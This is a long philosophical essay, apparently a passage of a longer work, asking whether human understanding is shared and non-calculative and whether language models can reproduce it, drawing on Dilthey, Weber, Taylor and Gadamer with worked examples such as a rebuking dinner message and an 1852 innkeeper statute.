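# Whether human understanding is shared and non-calculative, and whether algorithms can reproduce it

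## What does the claim say, and what would it rule out?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand a person, a text or a work of art. One long tradition, largely German in origin, holds that people understand together, within a shared way of life, that understanding is not a kind of calculation, and that it is valuable in itself. Some writers close to that tradition have concluded that no computer can understand a person in the way another person can, because computers run algorithms and algorithms only calculate. Functional accounts hold instead that understanding depends on what a system does or on how it is organised internally, whatever it is made of. If a functional account is right, nothing in principle prevents a machine from understanding. The disagreement predates today's conversational programs, but they have given it practical importance. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022),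 in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, point out that it bears on how far people can trust machines to care for the elderly or to teach children.

Here is an example of what the tradition has in mind. Ruth has twice cancelled dinner with her friend Daniel, and an hour before their third attempt she writes that work has kept her late again. Daniel answers: "Don't worry, I only cooked for one." Anyone who knows English can tell that Daniel made a single portion and that Ruth need not feel bad about wasted food. But Ruth also sees at once that Daniel is rebuking her by letting her know he had stopped expecting her before she wrote.

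To see this, Ruth combines facts that no dictionary contains, such as the two earlier evenings and Daniel's habit of hiding hurt behind politeness. She also sees that she now owes him an apology, or perhaps a protest. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts in such a remark, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies his distinction to language models. The locutionary act is saying the words, the illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them (Daniel rebukes Ruth), and the perlocutionary act is the effect on the hearer (Ruth is embarrassed). If Ruth knew only what the words mean, she would understand only the locutionary act.

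### The terms

*Understanding* is grasping how the parts of something fit together, rather than knowing separate facts about it. Ruth could have listed every fact about the three evenings and still missed the rebuke. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) starts its framework from the same everyday idea. *Interpretation* is working out what a text, action or artwork means, where more than one reading may be defensible. Daniel does joke about his cooking, so a third friend reading over Ruth's shoulder might reasonably argue that he was joking this time.

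Something is *intersubjective* when it exists between people who recognise and answer to one another, rather than in one mind alone. A promise is intersubjective, unlike a headache. If understanding is intersubjective, Ruth's grasp of the rebuke exists between two people, each of whom can ask the other "What did you mean by that?" and expect an answer. This is a stronger claim than that people learn to understand from others, which few would deny.

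*Instrumental* reason selects effective means to ends without assessing the ends. A commuter who looks up the quickest route to the office reasons instrumentally, because they take going to the office as given. An instrumental account of understanding equates understanding something with being able to predict it, control it or succeed at tasks about it. On this account, Ruth understands Daniel if she can predict what he will do next or persuade him. Thinkers in the tradition object that she may want to understand him simply because he is her friend.

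*Calculative* thinking is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for thinking that plans, reckons and optimises towards given ends. Drawing up a budget is calculative, and so is working out which apology would have the fewest downsides for Ruth. Just Tech's entry on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes a similar contrast between deciding and choosing. Weizenbaum saw deciding as a computational activity that someone could eventually program. He saw choosing as a product of judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

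An *algorithm* is a finite procedure, such as long division, that fixes every step in advance so that a person or a machine can carry it out mechanically. Something is *computable* if some algorithm can produce it, even if nobody can state a rule for it. Nobody can write down the rule by which people recognise a face, yet phones recognise faces by running algorithms. Spotting rebukes may therefore be computable even though no one can state a rule for it.

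### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to predict what text comes next. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve the predictions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the result, the base model, as a predictor and not yet an assistant, since it only continues the pattern it receives. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports roughly 13,000 such pairs for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, and millions for many modern systems. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and developers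 train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can check the answers instead, for example by running the code, and developers use the results as a further training signal. To answer a question, the finished model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes recent reasoning models as combining all this training with more computation during answering, much of it used to write out working before the answer.

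Every stage of this is algorithmic, because the computer multiplies and adds according to fixed instructions. But no programmer wrote an instruction about friends, dinners or rebukes. If a model's output identifies Daniel's message as a rebuke, a pattern spread over billions of numbers produced that output. Nobody set the pattern by hand, and researchers can interpret only part of it.

### The argument in five steps

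Writers seldom set out the whole claim at once. Put in order, it runs:

1. Some understanding, above all of persons and of what they say and make, is intersubjective.
2. Such understanding is not calculation, and it is not a means to some further end.
3. Accounts that leave this out rest on scientism, the view that the methods of the natural sciences are the only source of knowledge, or the standard for all of it.
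4. Algorithms only calculate.
5. So no algorithm can understand in this way.

Weizenbaum held an early version of the claim, which Angus (1979) reconstructs in *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book. A computer needs an "effective procedure", a set of rules that guarantees each successive state of the machine, and its instructions must contain all the information they need. But everyday talk relies on context that speakers take for granted. Angus sees scientism as the link between the book's two halves, one on computers as tools and the other on reason, because it leads people from the usefulness of the tool to the idea that every problem is technical. He also complains that Weizenbaum shows what is wrong with calculation but never quite explains what judgement is instead. This complaint applies to step 2 in any version of the claim, because "non-calculative" describes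 understanding by what it lacks.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two church departments, contains nearly the whole argument. It describes human intelligence as "exercised in relationships", with a contemplative side "beyond any utilitarian purpose", and AI as "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework". It holds that AI can only simulate true empathy, which includes grasping the meaning behind another person's silences, close to what Ruth did. The note criticises functional definitions of intelligence as reductive, whereas Weizenbaum attacked scientism. Its example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The note is less clear on whether AI's limit is permanent. One paragraph says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, while others treat the gap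 as a difference in kind.

Other writers focus on single steps. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) focuses on steps 2 and 4, holding that grasping a meaning takes more than manipulating signs in a finite number of operations. A contributor to Oxford University Press's blog (2024) gives step 5 in its strongest form. The contributor argues that attributing understanding to a program is a category mistake, which means assigning a thing to a kind it could never belong to, and that more computing power makes no difference.

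Step 5 follows from step 4 and the first half of step 2. If the understanding in question is not calculation, and algorithms only calculate, then algorithms do not understand in that way. The inference does not use steps 1 and 3, so it would hold even if they were false. It does require "calculation" to have the same meaning throughout, and the word could mean either planning and optimising towards given ends, as in Heidegger, or mechanically executing fixed steps.

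Steps 1 and 2 are independent. Two bookkeepers reconciling their accounts answer to one another for every error, and they calculate throughout. Someone alone in a gallery may come to see how the parts of a painting fit together without calculating or answering to anybody, though a defender of step 1 will say that the viewer learned to look from other people and could be wrong by their standards. Step 2 also joins two claims, either of which can hold without the other. A person who does sums for pleasure calculates, but not as a means to something else. A nurse who sees at a glance that a patient is frightened may not calculate at all, but she looks in order to treat.

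Step 3 is about why people hold the rival accounts, which doesn't settle whether those accounts are true. People sometimes reach true conclusions from bad assumptions, so a rival account could rest on scientism and still be correct. Step 4 is only about machines, so someone could reject it and still accept everything the tradition teaches about human beings.

Step 1 can also support the conclusion without any claim about calculation. If understanding a person involves being someone they can hold to account, then a machine that nobody can hold to account doesn't understand people, however it works inside.

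### Three meanings of "reproduce"

In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer report, 51 per cent of 480 researchers in natural-language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed. The wording did not specify a sense, so respondents may well have had different ones in mind. The question of whether an algorithm can reproduce human understanding is similarly ambiguous, because "reproduce" can mean matching the behaviour, having the same inner organisation, or having the standing of someone others can hold to what they say.

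An algorithm might reproduce the behaviour of someone who understands. Ruth pastes the exchange into a language model and asks what Daniel meant. If the output identifies the rebuke, explains it by the earlier cancellations and suggests a decent apology, it serves her as well as a perceptive friend's advice would. But a program can behave convincingly with very little understanding. ELIZA, which Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, played a psychotherapist. Angus explains that Weizenbaum chose a non-directive style of therapy so that the patient would supply the context and knowledge of the world. People still credited the program with understanding, which astonished Weizenbaum. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes these conversations as convincing communication in which only one side understood.

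A system's inner organisation is how it arrives at its replies. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that finds its replies in a look-up table. A large enough table might contain a perfect answer to Ruth's question but nothing that corresponds to Daniel, his expectations or his disappointment. Another machine might work out the same answer, word for word, from an internal model of what Daniel expected and what then happened. Only the second machine would resemble Ruth in how it reached the answer.

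Standing is a separate matter. Suppose Daniel lets a language model answer his messages while he is busy, and it sends Ruth the same sentence, "Don't worry, I only cooked for one." The behaviour matches exactly, but nobody has rebuked her. If she replies that this is unfair, the model can produce a defence or an apology, but it has no friendship to lose, and she cannot hold it to its word next month. Once she learns what happened, she will turn to Daniel. He may disown the message, or he may make the rebuke his own by admitting that it was about right.

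Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds a theory on this difference. In this theory, undertaking a commitment means occupying a place in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions, and withdraw one's entitlement to say it. The criterion is "not behavioral but positional", so no test result could show that a system meets it, and greater capability brings a system no closer to meeting it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend, though people can still judge the sentence true or false. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) likewise accepts that norms apply to a model's outputs but denies that the model is a proper subject of responsibility for them.

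The three works give different reasons why the standing is missing, and so differ on what could supply it. *A Categorical Analysis* holds that commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* attributes the lack to how transformers, the network design behind these models, generate text by probability. Both make standing depend on a system's internal makeup, so they seem to leave room for a differently built machine to have it. Fenoglio holds that people confer standing within their practices, and that no fact about an isolated system could establish it. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems standing.

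Some philosophers doubt that any of this matters to communication. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) cites several authors who think chatbots make assertions, and quotes an example from two of them, Freiman and Miller. They ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same message over the same loudspeaker, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari replies that to assert something, in the central cases, is to give one's word, and that this takes a kind of respect for the hearer, a disposition to weigh the hearer's aims and act accordingly. He argues that present-day models lack this disposition. He tentatively suggests that people may learn from a model as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

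The five-step argument rules out different things depending on what "reproduce" means in its conclusion. If the conclusion is about standing, a machine could interpret Daniel as well as any friend could, and the only thing ruled out is its being a party to the exchange as a friend is. If the conclusion is about inner organisation, a machine could still behave flawlessly, but the process behind its behaviour would not be understanding. The argument rules out the behaviour itself only if we add the premise that people who understand one another respond in ways no algorithm could produce. It would then predict failures that a test could in principle detect.

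## Is understanding people different from explaining nature?

Anyone who holds that understanding a person is not calculation needs to say what it is instead. German historians and philosophers proposed several answers in the nineteenth century, while arguing about whether history should become a science like physics. They contrasted *Verstehen*, grasping the meaning of what people do and make, with *Erklären*, explaining an event by its causes. If a roof falls in, an engineer explains the collapse by the weight of the snow and the strength of the beams. If the tenant then stops paying rent, her landlord wants to know what she means by it. She may be protesting, or she may have spent the money on a hotel.

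The landlord's question seems to differ from the engineer's, but it is not obvious how. Tenants may be a different kind of thing from roofs, studying them may require a different method, or the landlord may need a kind of understanding that the engineer doesn't. These possibilities have different consequences for machines.

### Droysen and Dilthey

The contrast goes back to the historian Johann Gustav Droysen's *Grundriss der Historik*, a lecture outline he first printed for his students in 1858. In the English version, *Principles of History*, he says that philosophers and theologians find out, physicists explain and historians understand. Droysen points out that historians never have the past itself in front of them, only what remains of it, such as letters, laws and roads. They can understand these remains because people made them, and historians are people too. When we hear a cry of anguish,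 we sense the anguish of the person crying, but we understand animals and plants only in part, by fitting them to our own categories.

Droysen thought that understanding involved inference from a single utterance to the whole person and back again. But he distinguished the act of understanding itself from these logical steps, describing it as an immediate intuition in which "soul blends with soul". This leaves it unclear how a historian would notice that an intuition was wrong, for example if the cry came from an actor rehearsing next door.

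Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), the philosopher who made the contrast famous, at first hoped that the human sciences, his term for the humanities and social sciences, would find their own laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he formulated three laws for how poets transform images, but backed away from such purely psychological explanations after 1887. In 1894 he wrote that we explain by intellect alone but understand with all the powers of the mind together.

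Dilthey started from *lived experience*, experience as a person has it before analysing it. In one of his examples, he is tired, looks through his files, and worries about how much work his unfinished manuscripts still need. He doesn't have to infer that the worry is about the manuscripts, because that is part of the worry. A physicist who observes one event and then another, by contrast, needs a hypothesis to connect them.

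By 1900 Dilthey no longer thought lived experience was enough, even for understanding oneself. People know themselves and one another through *expressions*, and some expressions reveal more than others. The statement that two plus two equals four reveals nothing about the speaker. Someone who picks up a hammer beside nails and boards reveals an intention, and perhaps a trade. A gesture, a confession or a poem can reveal more than the person knew, and we judge it truthful or untruthful rather than true or false.

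Understanding an expression means working back from it to what produced it. Dilthey added *re-experiencing*, which follows events forwards as they unfold. Someone who reads a lyric poem line by line goes through a sequence of experience that the poet has given to an ideal speaker, not the poet's own. Dilthey likewise thought that a play expresses a relation among its plot, mood and motifs, which the playwright created but which can be separated from anything in the playwright's mind. His mature account differs greatly from Droysen's, which describes understanding as a blending of souls.

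Dilthey's account also brings the human and natural sciences closer together than the slogan suggests. He thought most understanding is elementary. A child understands why the chairs in a room are arranged as they are because she has grown up among people who arrange rooms. When something fails to fit, we need a higher understanding that relies on inductive inference and on wider contexts, such as the conventions of a literary genre. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus objected that Dilthey's psychology used hypotheses much as its rivals did, and Dilthey answered that he had only wanted to keep them out of its foundations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he never divided the world into a realm of causes and a realm of freedom.

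### A sentence with two readings

Dilthey wrote a biography of the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834), who had divided hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, into a grammatical side and a psychological side. On the grammatical side, an interpreter asks what the words could mean in the language the author shared with the first readers. On the psychological side, the interpreter asks what this author was doing with those words, given the author's habits, life and occasion for writing. Interpreters have to keep moving between the two, and Schleiermacher thought there could be no rules for exactly how to do this.

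Suppose Mira sends her first novel to Hale, who taught her twenty years ago. Hale replies with a card: "Thank you for the book. I shall waste no time reading it. Your persistence has always amazed me."

Mira starts with the language. To waste no time doing something usually means to do it at once, so Hale is probably promising to read the novel straight away. But he could also mean that reading it would be a waste of time, and Mira can't tell from the grammar alone which he meant.

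Hale was known for insults that looked like courtesies, so the unkind reading is more likely than it would be from anyone else. Mira looks to the next sentence for help. There, "persistence" is praise for years of work if Hale is eager to read the book, but a jibe at someone who never knows when to stop if he is not. So she cannot interpret this sentence until she has decided what the previous one means.

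This is the *hermeneutic circle*, in which the parts of a text get their meaning from the whole, but a reader can reach the whole only through the parts. Mira makes progress by bringing in more of the whole. On the back of the card, Hale has proposed lunch in a fortnight "to quarrel about the ending". He would hardly suggest that if he did not mean to read the novel, so the eager reading now fits, and she takes "persistence" as praise. She also revises her picture of Hale a little, since perhaps he was only ever rude to students he liked.

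A suspicious friend could reply that the lunch is an even crueller joke. Nothing on the card strictly refutes this, but the friend needs more and more assumptions to maintain that reading. Readings can fail, as a wrong crossword answer does when none of the crossing words fit, so the circle is not the fallacy of assuming what one sets out to prove. Doctors reason in a similar circle when they use a patient's history to interpret a shadow on an X-ray and then reconsider the history in light of the shadow.

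### Weber's two requirements

In *Definition of Sociology* (1921), the sociologist Max Weber tried to bring Verstehen and Erklären together. He defined sociology as a science that interprets social action in order to explain its course and effects causally. Anybody can see that a man is chopping wood, but to understand why, we need to place the act in a wider context of meaning. He may be earning a wage, stocking up on fuel for himself, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage.

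Each of these makes sense, so making sense is not enough to show that an interpretation is correct. Weber writes that even the clearest interpretation remains only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis". People hide their motives from themselves, and actions that look alike can come from opposite motives. Someone may also feel several conflicting impulses, all of them intelligible, and an observer can judge their strength only from what the person finally does.

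Weber therefore required an interpretation to be adequate in two ways. It is *adequate on the level of meaning* if the parts of the conduct together form what we recognise, given our usual ways of thinking and feeling, as a typical complex of meaning. It is *causally adequate* if established generalisations from experience make it probable that events will go this way. In Weber's example from arithmetic, whether a solution to a sum is correct by our norms of calculation is a matter of meaning, while how likely people are to reach the correct solution, or to make a typical mistake, is a causal matter.

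Mira's interpretation of the card is adequate in meaning if everything on the card is consistent with everything else on it. It is causally adequate only if people who write such cards generally go on to read the book.

Weber's example of an interpretation confirmed by evidence is Gresham's law, the principle that people spend debased coins and hoard good ones. The reasoning is easy to follow, and statistics show that undervalued coins do vanish from circulation. The historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon and Salamis shaped Western culture is much harder to confirm. The only supporting evidence comes from a few places where the Persians won, such as Jerusalem and Egypt, so the theory has to rely on its plausibility. Causal evidence is not enough by itself either. Weber holds that without meaning, even a perfectly regular pattern of behaviour is an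 "incomprehensible statistical probability".

Fritz Ringer, in *Max Weber's Methodology*, credits Weber with resolving the tension between the explanatory and interpretive traditions, partly by tracing particular outcomes to their particular causes. Weber also denied that Verstehen, or interpretive understanding, depends on reliving another person's experience. Imagining oneself in that person's place helps, but "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar".

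### The neighbour's firewood

In *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948), the American sociologist Theodore Abel analysed the method using an example about his neighbour. During a sudden cold spell, the neighbour gets up from his desk, chops some wood and lights a fire. Abel concludes at once that the neighbour felt chilly and wanted to get warm, then examines how he reached this conclusion. He had taken the drop in temperature to mean that the neighbour felt cold, and the fire to be a way of getting warm. He had then connected the two with a maxim familiar from his own life, that people who feel cold look for warmth.

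In Abel's view, the operation only applies what the observer already believes from personal experience, so it adds nothing to our knowledge. It shows only that a connection is possible, since the neighbour may have lit the fire because he was expecting guests. It is also suspiciously easy to find familiar maxims that fit opposite outcomes. We can explain a fall in farmers' marriages after a bad harvest by saying that worried people put off commitments, and a rise by saying that they seek comfort in one another.

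Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who thought that all explanation relies on general laws, had made a similar point about historians in 1942. He argued that empathy may suggest a hypothesis about why someone acted but cannot test it, and that historians can manage without empathy. A historian who cannot imagine being paranoid may still explain a paranoid ruler's conduct from what psychologists know about paranoia. Hempel also distrusted the feeling of having understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates his worry with conspiracy theorists, who get a rich sense of understanding from very poor explanations. It adds that positivist critics, including Abel, suspected people of projecting their own concerns onto others. These critics also denied that reliving an experience explains it, because people often live through events without being able to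 say why they happened.

These objections are serious for Droysen, who relies on intuition and gives no way to check it. They matter little for Weber, who agreed that interpretations are hypotheses and had already said that they need testing. The point about feelings also doesn't show that understanding is worthless. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that a person can feel that they understand something without understanding it, and can understand it without having that feeling.

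Abel's example also makes interpretation look easier than it is, because everyone shares the maxim about cold and warmth and hardly anything is left to interpret. Researchers also have to decide which cases belong together before they can test a generalisation about why people chop wood. Weber's wage-earner and his angry man make the same movements with the axe. A researcher who classes their actions as the same, or as different, has already interpreted them, and it is fair to ask what could show that the interpretation was right.

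### Taylor's self-interpreting animal

Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), argues against the ideal of building social science on *brute data*, meaning data that nobody can call into question by offering a different interpretation. Some facts about people come close to being brute data. If a member raises her hand at the right moment in a meeting, she has voted for the motion. But she may also be saving her party's honour or defending free speech, and these descriptions tell us why she voted that way.

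Political scientists answered this by treating such meanings as opinions, measuring them with questionnaires and looking for correlations with behaviour. A critic might object that writing the questionnaire takes interpretation. The political scientists would reply, much as Hempel does about empathy, that interpretation belongs to discovering a hypothesis, not verifying it, since the correlation holds whatever hunch led to it.

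Taylor accepts the correlation but thinks it leaves out the meanings that make up the practices themselves. His example is negotiation. People can bargain in good or bad faith, or break off talks, only if they see themselves as separate parties who are free to agree or not. Taylor contrasts this with accounts of the traditional Japanese village, which put a high value on unanimous decisions and had no place for opposed parties pushing for the best terms. The villagers lacked the practice of negotiation itself, not just a word for it. Negotiation depends on the concepts of the people involved in a way that the motion of the planets does not.

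Something similar is true of a single person's feelings. To explain shame, we have to mention shameful situations and the wish to hide, but hiding out of shame differs from hiding from an armed pursuer, and we cannot explain the difference without mentioning shame. The words people have for their feelings also change what they feel. A man who comes to see his long grievance against his sister as envy may no longer be able to resent her in the same way. Taylor does not conclude that the man's feelings are whatever he thinks they are, since he could be deceiving himself and other people might see it. But the man's interpretation of himself is part of what there is to interpret. In this sense human beings, unlike planets and coins, are self-interpreting animals.

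Taylor argues that if somebody rejects an interpretation of such a creature, we can only offer further interpretations and hope they persuade. Sometimes a person may have to change their life to see the point. Exact prediction cannot settle the disagreement, for three reasons. Outside events interfere with human affairs, as they do with the weather. Slight differences of interpretation can lead to very different forecasts. Most importantly, people invent new concepts and then live by them. Medieval Catholics and Puritans had only words of condemnation for each other, such as "heretic" and "idolater". Later scholars, with a general concept of the sacred, could describe the Reformation as a change in people's relation to it, but nobody could have predicted the change in those terms.

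The claim about self-interpretation is the stronger one. It explains why even a complete list of people's movements would leave out the fact that they were negotiating. The claim that nothing neutral can settle an interpretation needs more care. Two people who disagree may still share evidence, even if that evidence requires interpretation. Mira and her suspicious friend both take Hale's card to propose a lunch, and if Hale arrives with the novel full of pencilled notes, the friend ought to give in. Taylor says that we check people's accounts of themselves against the rest of their behaviour. His argument shows that agreement is not guaranteed, because someone can always reinterpret the notes too, but it does not show that every reading is equally good.

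He does offer a test for harder cases. The better of two positions lets its holder understand both their own stand and their opponent's, when the opponent cannot do the same. He admits that this will only convince those who already hold the better position. Both sides in a bitter dispute usually believe that they see through the other, so the test is of little use where people most need one. His case against prediction is also narrower than it sounds, because it applies to new ways of life and not to everyday plans such as friends meeting for lunch.

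### Ends worth pursuing, and explanations worth having

Taylor's argument is mainly about what people are like, while the philosopher Stephen Grimm looks at what we do when we understand them. Grimm holds that to understand people, we must grasp structure, causal or otherwise, and also take what they pursue to be good in some way. Felipe Morales describes the view this way in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, which examines it critically.

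Suppose a colleague spends every Sunday morning ringing church bells. You might know that she loves it, know what time she gets up and predict that she will turn down a trip to the coast. You may still be baffled until you see what is good about it, such as the difficulty of keeping time with seven other people or the sound going out over the town. Natural science doesn't require this, because we can understand why water freezes without seeing anything good about freezing.

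We seem to understand people whose aims we find worthless or evil, which is a difficulty for Grimm's view. A historian should not have to regard a massacre as worth carrying out in order to understand it. The view is more plausible if it requires only that the historian see how the killing could have looked like justice or safety to those who did it. But then the historian may just be grasping more structure: what these people valued and how those values led them to act. Weber thought that some ultimate values are so remote from our own that we have to accept them as given, but that we can still make some sense of the actions that follow from them. We seem to understand a person more fully when we see their end as good, but we can understand a good deal without seeing it that way.

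The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005) regarded explaining and understanding as stages of one process, in which explaining more means understanding better. A reader guesses what a story means, then studies how it works, for instance how its episodes mirror one another or which conventions it breaks. This analysis can take her back to the story with a better guess. Ricoeur thought that writing frees a text from its author's intentions, so the reader is not trying to recover the author's state of mind, which analysis might spoil. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* similarly holds that a science of human beings must explain as much as it can, and that the real problem is where explanation belongs within understanding.

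This fits everyday life better than a strict division does. A woman who keeps snapping at her husband may look for a reason in what he says, until a doctor tells her that her thyroid is overactive. Learning the cause helps her understand her remarks, some of which meant less than she and her husband had supposed. Critical theorists, who study how power and economic conditions shape what people think, make the same point about whole societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that processes people are unaware of are often crucial for understanding them. It also reports Hans-Georg Gadamer's objection to reliving, which is that interpreters can never leave their own outlook behind.

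### Where the difference lies

The clearest difference is in the subject matter. People act with some description of what they are doing in mind, and that description partly determines what the action is. But this is true whether a person or a machine is studying them. Neither a historian nor a machine would have the concepts needed to forecast a religious movement that does not yet exist.

Interpreters and natural scientists both propose hypotheses, check whether the parts fit together and look for counterexamples. But interpreters' hypotheses are about people's reasons, and much of their evidence must itself be interpreted. If Weber is right that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar, neither difference requires interpreters to resemble the people they study.

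Taylor did think the method was out of reach for the machines of 1971. He described computer models of intelligence as the most rigorous form of the outlook he opposed, because they apply explicit procedures to brute data and leave no room for intuition. The first stage of training a language model seems to fit this description, since nobody disputes which word comes next in a given text. Yet the texts consist largely of people interpreting themselves and one another, and in later training people judge the model's answers. A model trained on this material might acquire interpretations that no one has put into rules, or only correlations between phrases. We cannot determine which from Taylor's argument, and would have to examine what the model does and how it is organised inside.

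For machines, the most important possible difference is in the kind of grasp that understanding people requires. If understanding the bell-ringer takes only a good representation of what draws her to the bells and how it bears on the rest of her life, a machine with the right inner organisation could understand her. If it also takes being drawn to something oneself, as Dilthey's emphasis on feeling and will suggests, a system that doesn't want or enjoy anything could describe her perfectly and still not understand her in this way. The arguments for Verstehen make a good case that people often use feeling and will to understand one another, but a weaker case that they must, since Weber's historian needs very little of either.

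None of this requires a partner who can respond. Caesar cannot correct his historians, accept an apology from them or hold them to anything they say. If they still understand him, anyone who thinks understanding requires such a partner will need a different argument.

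## Does interpretation depend on a tradition, and do language models have one?

In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that people can understand the past only because it has already shaped them. Historians who study Caesar, for example, use a calendar that descends from his, and some grew up speaking languages in which the word for an emperor, *Kaiser* or *tsar*, comes from his name. If Gadamer was right, an interpreter needs a tradition, so we have to ask whether a language model has one.

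### The innkeeper and the electric car

Gadamer thought that judges show more clearly than other readers what every interpreter does, so consider an imaginary statute. An Act of 1852, still in force, requires innkeepers to give any paying traveller a bed, along with "shelter and feed for the beast that carries him". A woman arrives at an inn in an electric car with an almost empty battery. The innkeeper rents her a room but refuses to let her charge the car, even for money. She misses a day's work and sues him, and a judge has to decide whether the Act covers the car.

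Before the judge finishes reading the sentence, she already assumes that the Act concerns ordinary travel and that a law from 1852 can still bind an inn. Gadamer calls such assumptions *Vorurteile*. Translators usually write "prejudices", but the word literally means "fore-judgements", judgements people make before examining everything relevant. Enlightenment thinkers wanted to get rid of them. Gadamer replied that this wish was itself a prejudice, and that a reader without fore-judgements would not know what to look for. Some fore-judgements are false, and the judge may discover which ones when the text does not fit them.

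Her fore-judgements are part of her *horizon*, meaning everything she can see or ask from her place in history. She can hardly avoid asking about charging points, which nobody could have asked about in 1852. The past helped shape this horizon. Earlier rulings about inns influenced her training, and the old law itself may have contributed to the widespread feeling, which she shares, that an innkeeper ought not to strand a guest in the snow. Gadamer calls this kind of influence the *history of effects*, and he thinks it affects interpreters whether or not they notice it. They can become aware of it, which he calls *effective-historical consciousness*, but never completely, because that would require stepping outside history.

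To understand the Act, the judge looks for the question its drafters were trying to answer, an idea Gadamer took from the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood. The Act may apply to cars if the drafters were asking how to keep travellers from getting stuck, but not if they were asking how to keep horses from dying of cold. *Entendimiento lingüístico según Gadamer* (Cuchumbé Holguín, 2026) explains that, for Gadamer, asking about something means exposing what is questionable about it. The judge must therefore treat her own question as open too, and be prepared to find that the Act does not help the traveller, however sorry she feels for her.

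Suppose she decides that the drafters wanted guests to be able to continue their journeys. This describes the duty in a way that makes sense of both the horse and the car. She has not reproduced the thinking of a Victorian legislator, who never thought about batteries, or simply read her own wishes into the Act. Gadamer calls this a *fusion of horizons*. *From "toads" to "princes"*, a study of the Chinese translation of *Counselling for Toads*, quotes his remark that understanding is "always the fusion of these horizons supposedly existing by themselves". He writes "supposedly" because the judge's horizon already contained much of the past before she opened the statute book.

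In Gadamer's view, understanding the Act and applying it to the car were a single step. She learned what the duty was by working out what it demanded of this innkeeper on this night, much as people in Aristotle's ethics learn what courage is by seeing what it requires of them in a particular danger. He thought the same was true of a legal historian with no case to decide, who still has to work out, from the standpoint of the present, what the Act would have required of somebody.

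### Could the judge be wrong?

The American literary critic E. D. Hirsch, in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), objected that Gadamer had confused meaning with significance. Hirsch held that a text's *meaning* is what its author used the words to convey, and that it never changes. Its *significance* is how that meaning relates to something else, such as a later reader's concerns or a new invention, which changes all the time. On this view, the judge should first have asked what the drafters meant by "beast", and only then how that meaning bears on electric cars.

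Hirsch worried that without a fixed meaning nobody can misread anything. If a second judge fuses her horizon with that of the Act and rules for the innkeeper, neither judge has grounds to call the other mistaken. The tradition cannot settle the disagreement, because it contains conflicting readings and keeps changing. Hirsch also found the idea of fusion puzzling. To combine the drafters' outlook with her own, the judge would first have to grasp the drafters' outlook, which looks very much like the recovery of the original meaning that Gadamer rejected.

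Gadamer replied to such critics that he was describing what happens whenever people understand something, with or without a method, and was not recommending a method. He did not think that every reading is acceptable, and he criticised the French poet Paul Valéry for suggesting that readers may make what they like of a poem. Readers begin by presuming that a text is coherent and contains some truth, and they have difficulty if they force a reading on it. If another clause in the Act fixed the price of oats, for example, the judge would have to explain it. Gadamer also thought that time helps, because readings that served a passing interest are easier to recognise once that interest has faded.

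Gadamer would respond to Hirsch's distinction by saying that the judge cannot establish the 1852 meaning before comparing it with the present, because she has to identify that meaning in her own language and with her own sense of what an inn is for.

Hirsch can accept some of this, because he allowed that authors can mean a *type* of thing, including examples they never imagined. The drafters may have used "beast" to mean an animal, or to mean whatever carries a guest and needs replenishing overnight. In the second case, the car falls under the original meaning and the judge has not changed it. A record of the debates might show which they meant, and both Hirsch and Gadamer would want her to read it. If there is no record, she has to ask which type makes better sense of the duty, and Gadamer's description of her work then seems more accurate than Hirsch's.

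But Hirsch is right that when two judges disagree, a description of how judges interpret does not show which of them is correct. The passage of time does not help a judge who has to rule soon. Jürgen Habermas, another German philosopher, added that a tradition can pass on the interests of the powerful along with its wisdom.

The dispute affects what we should require of a machine. If interpreting correctly means recovering a fixed meaning, a system that recovers it reliably is a good interpreter, whatever its history. If Gadamer is right, an interpreter also needs a standpoint from which to ask questions, and must be able to recognize when that standpoint is too narrow.

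### What Pinell finds missing

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Speak Our Language?* (2024), Phillip Pinell used Gadamer's account to argue that generative language models have not acquired natural language. According to Razeghi's *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), Pinell says the models lack grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Pinell accepts that their text is fluent, but he holds that language is more than grammar because people use it to engage with the world and to pass on a tradition.

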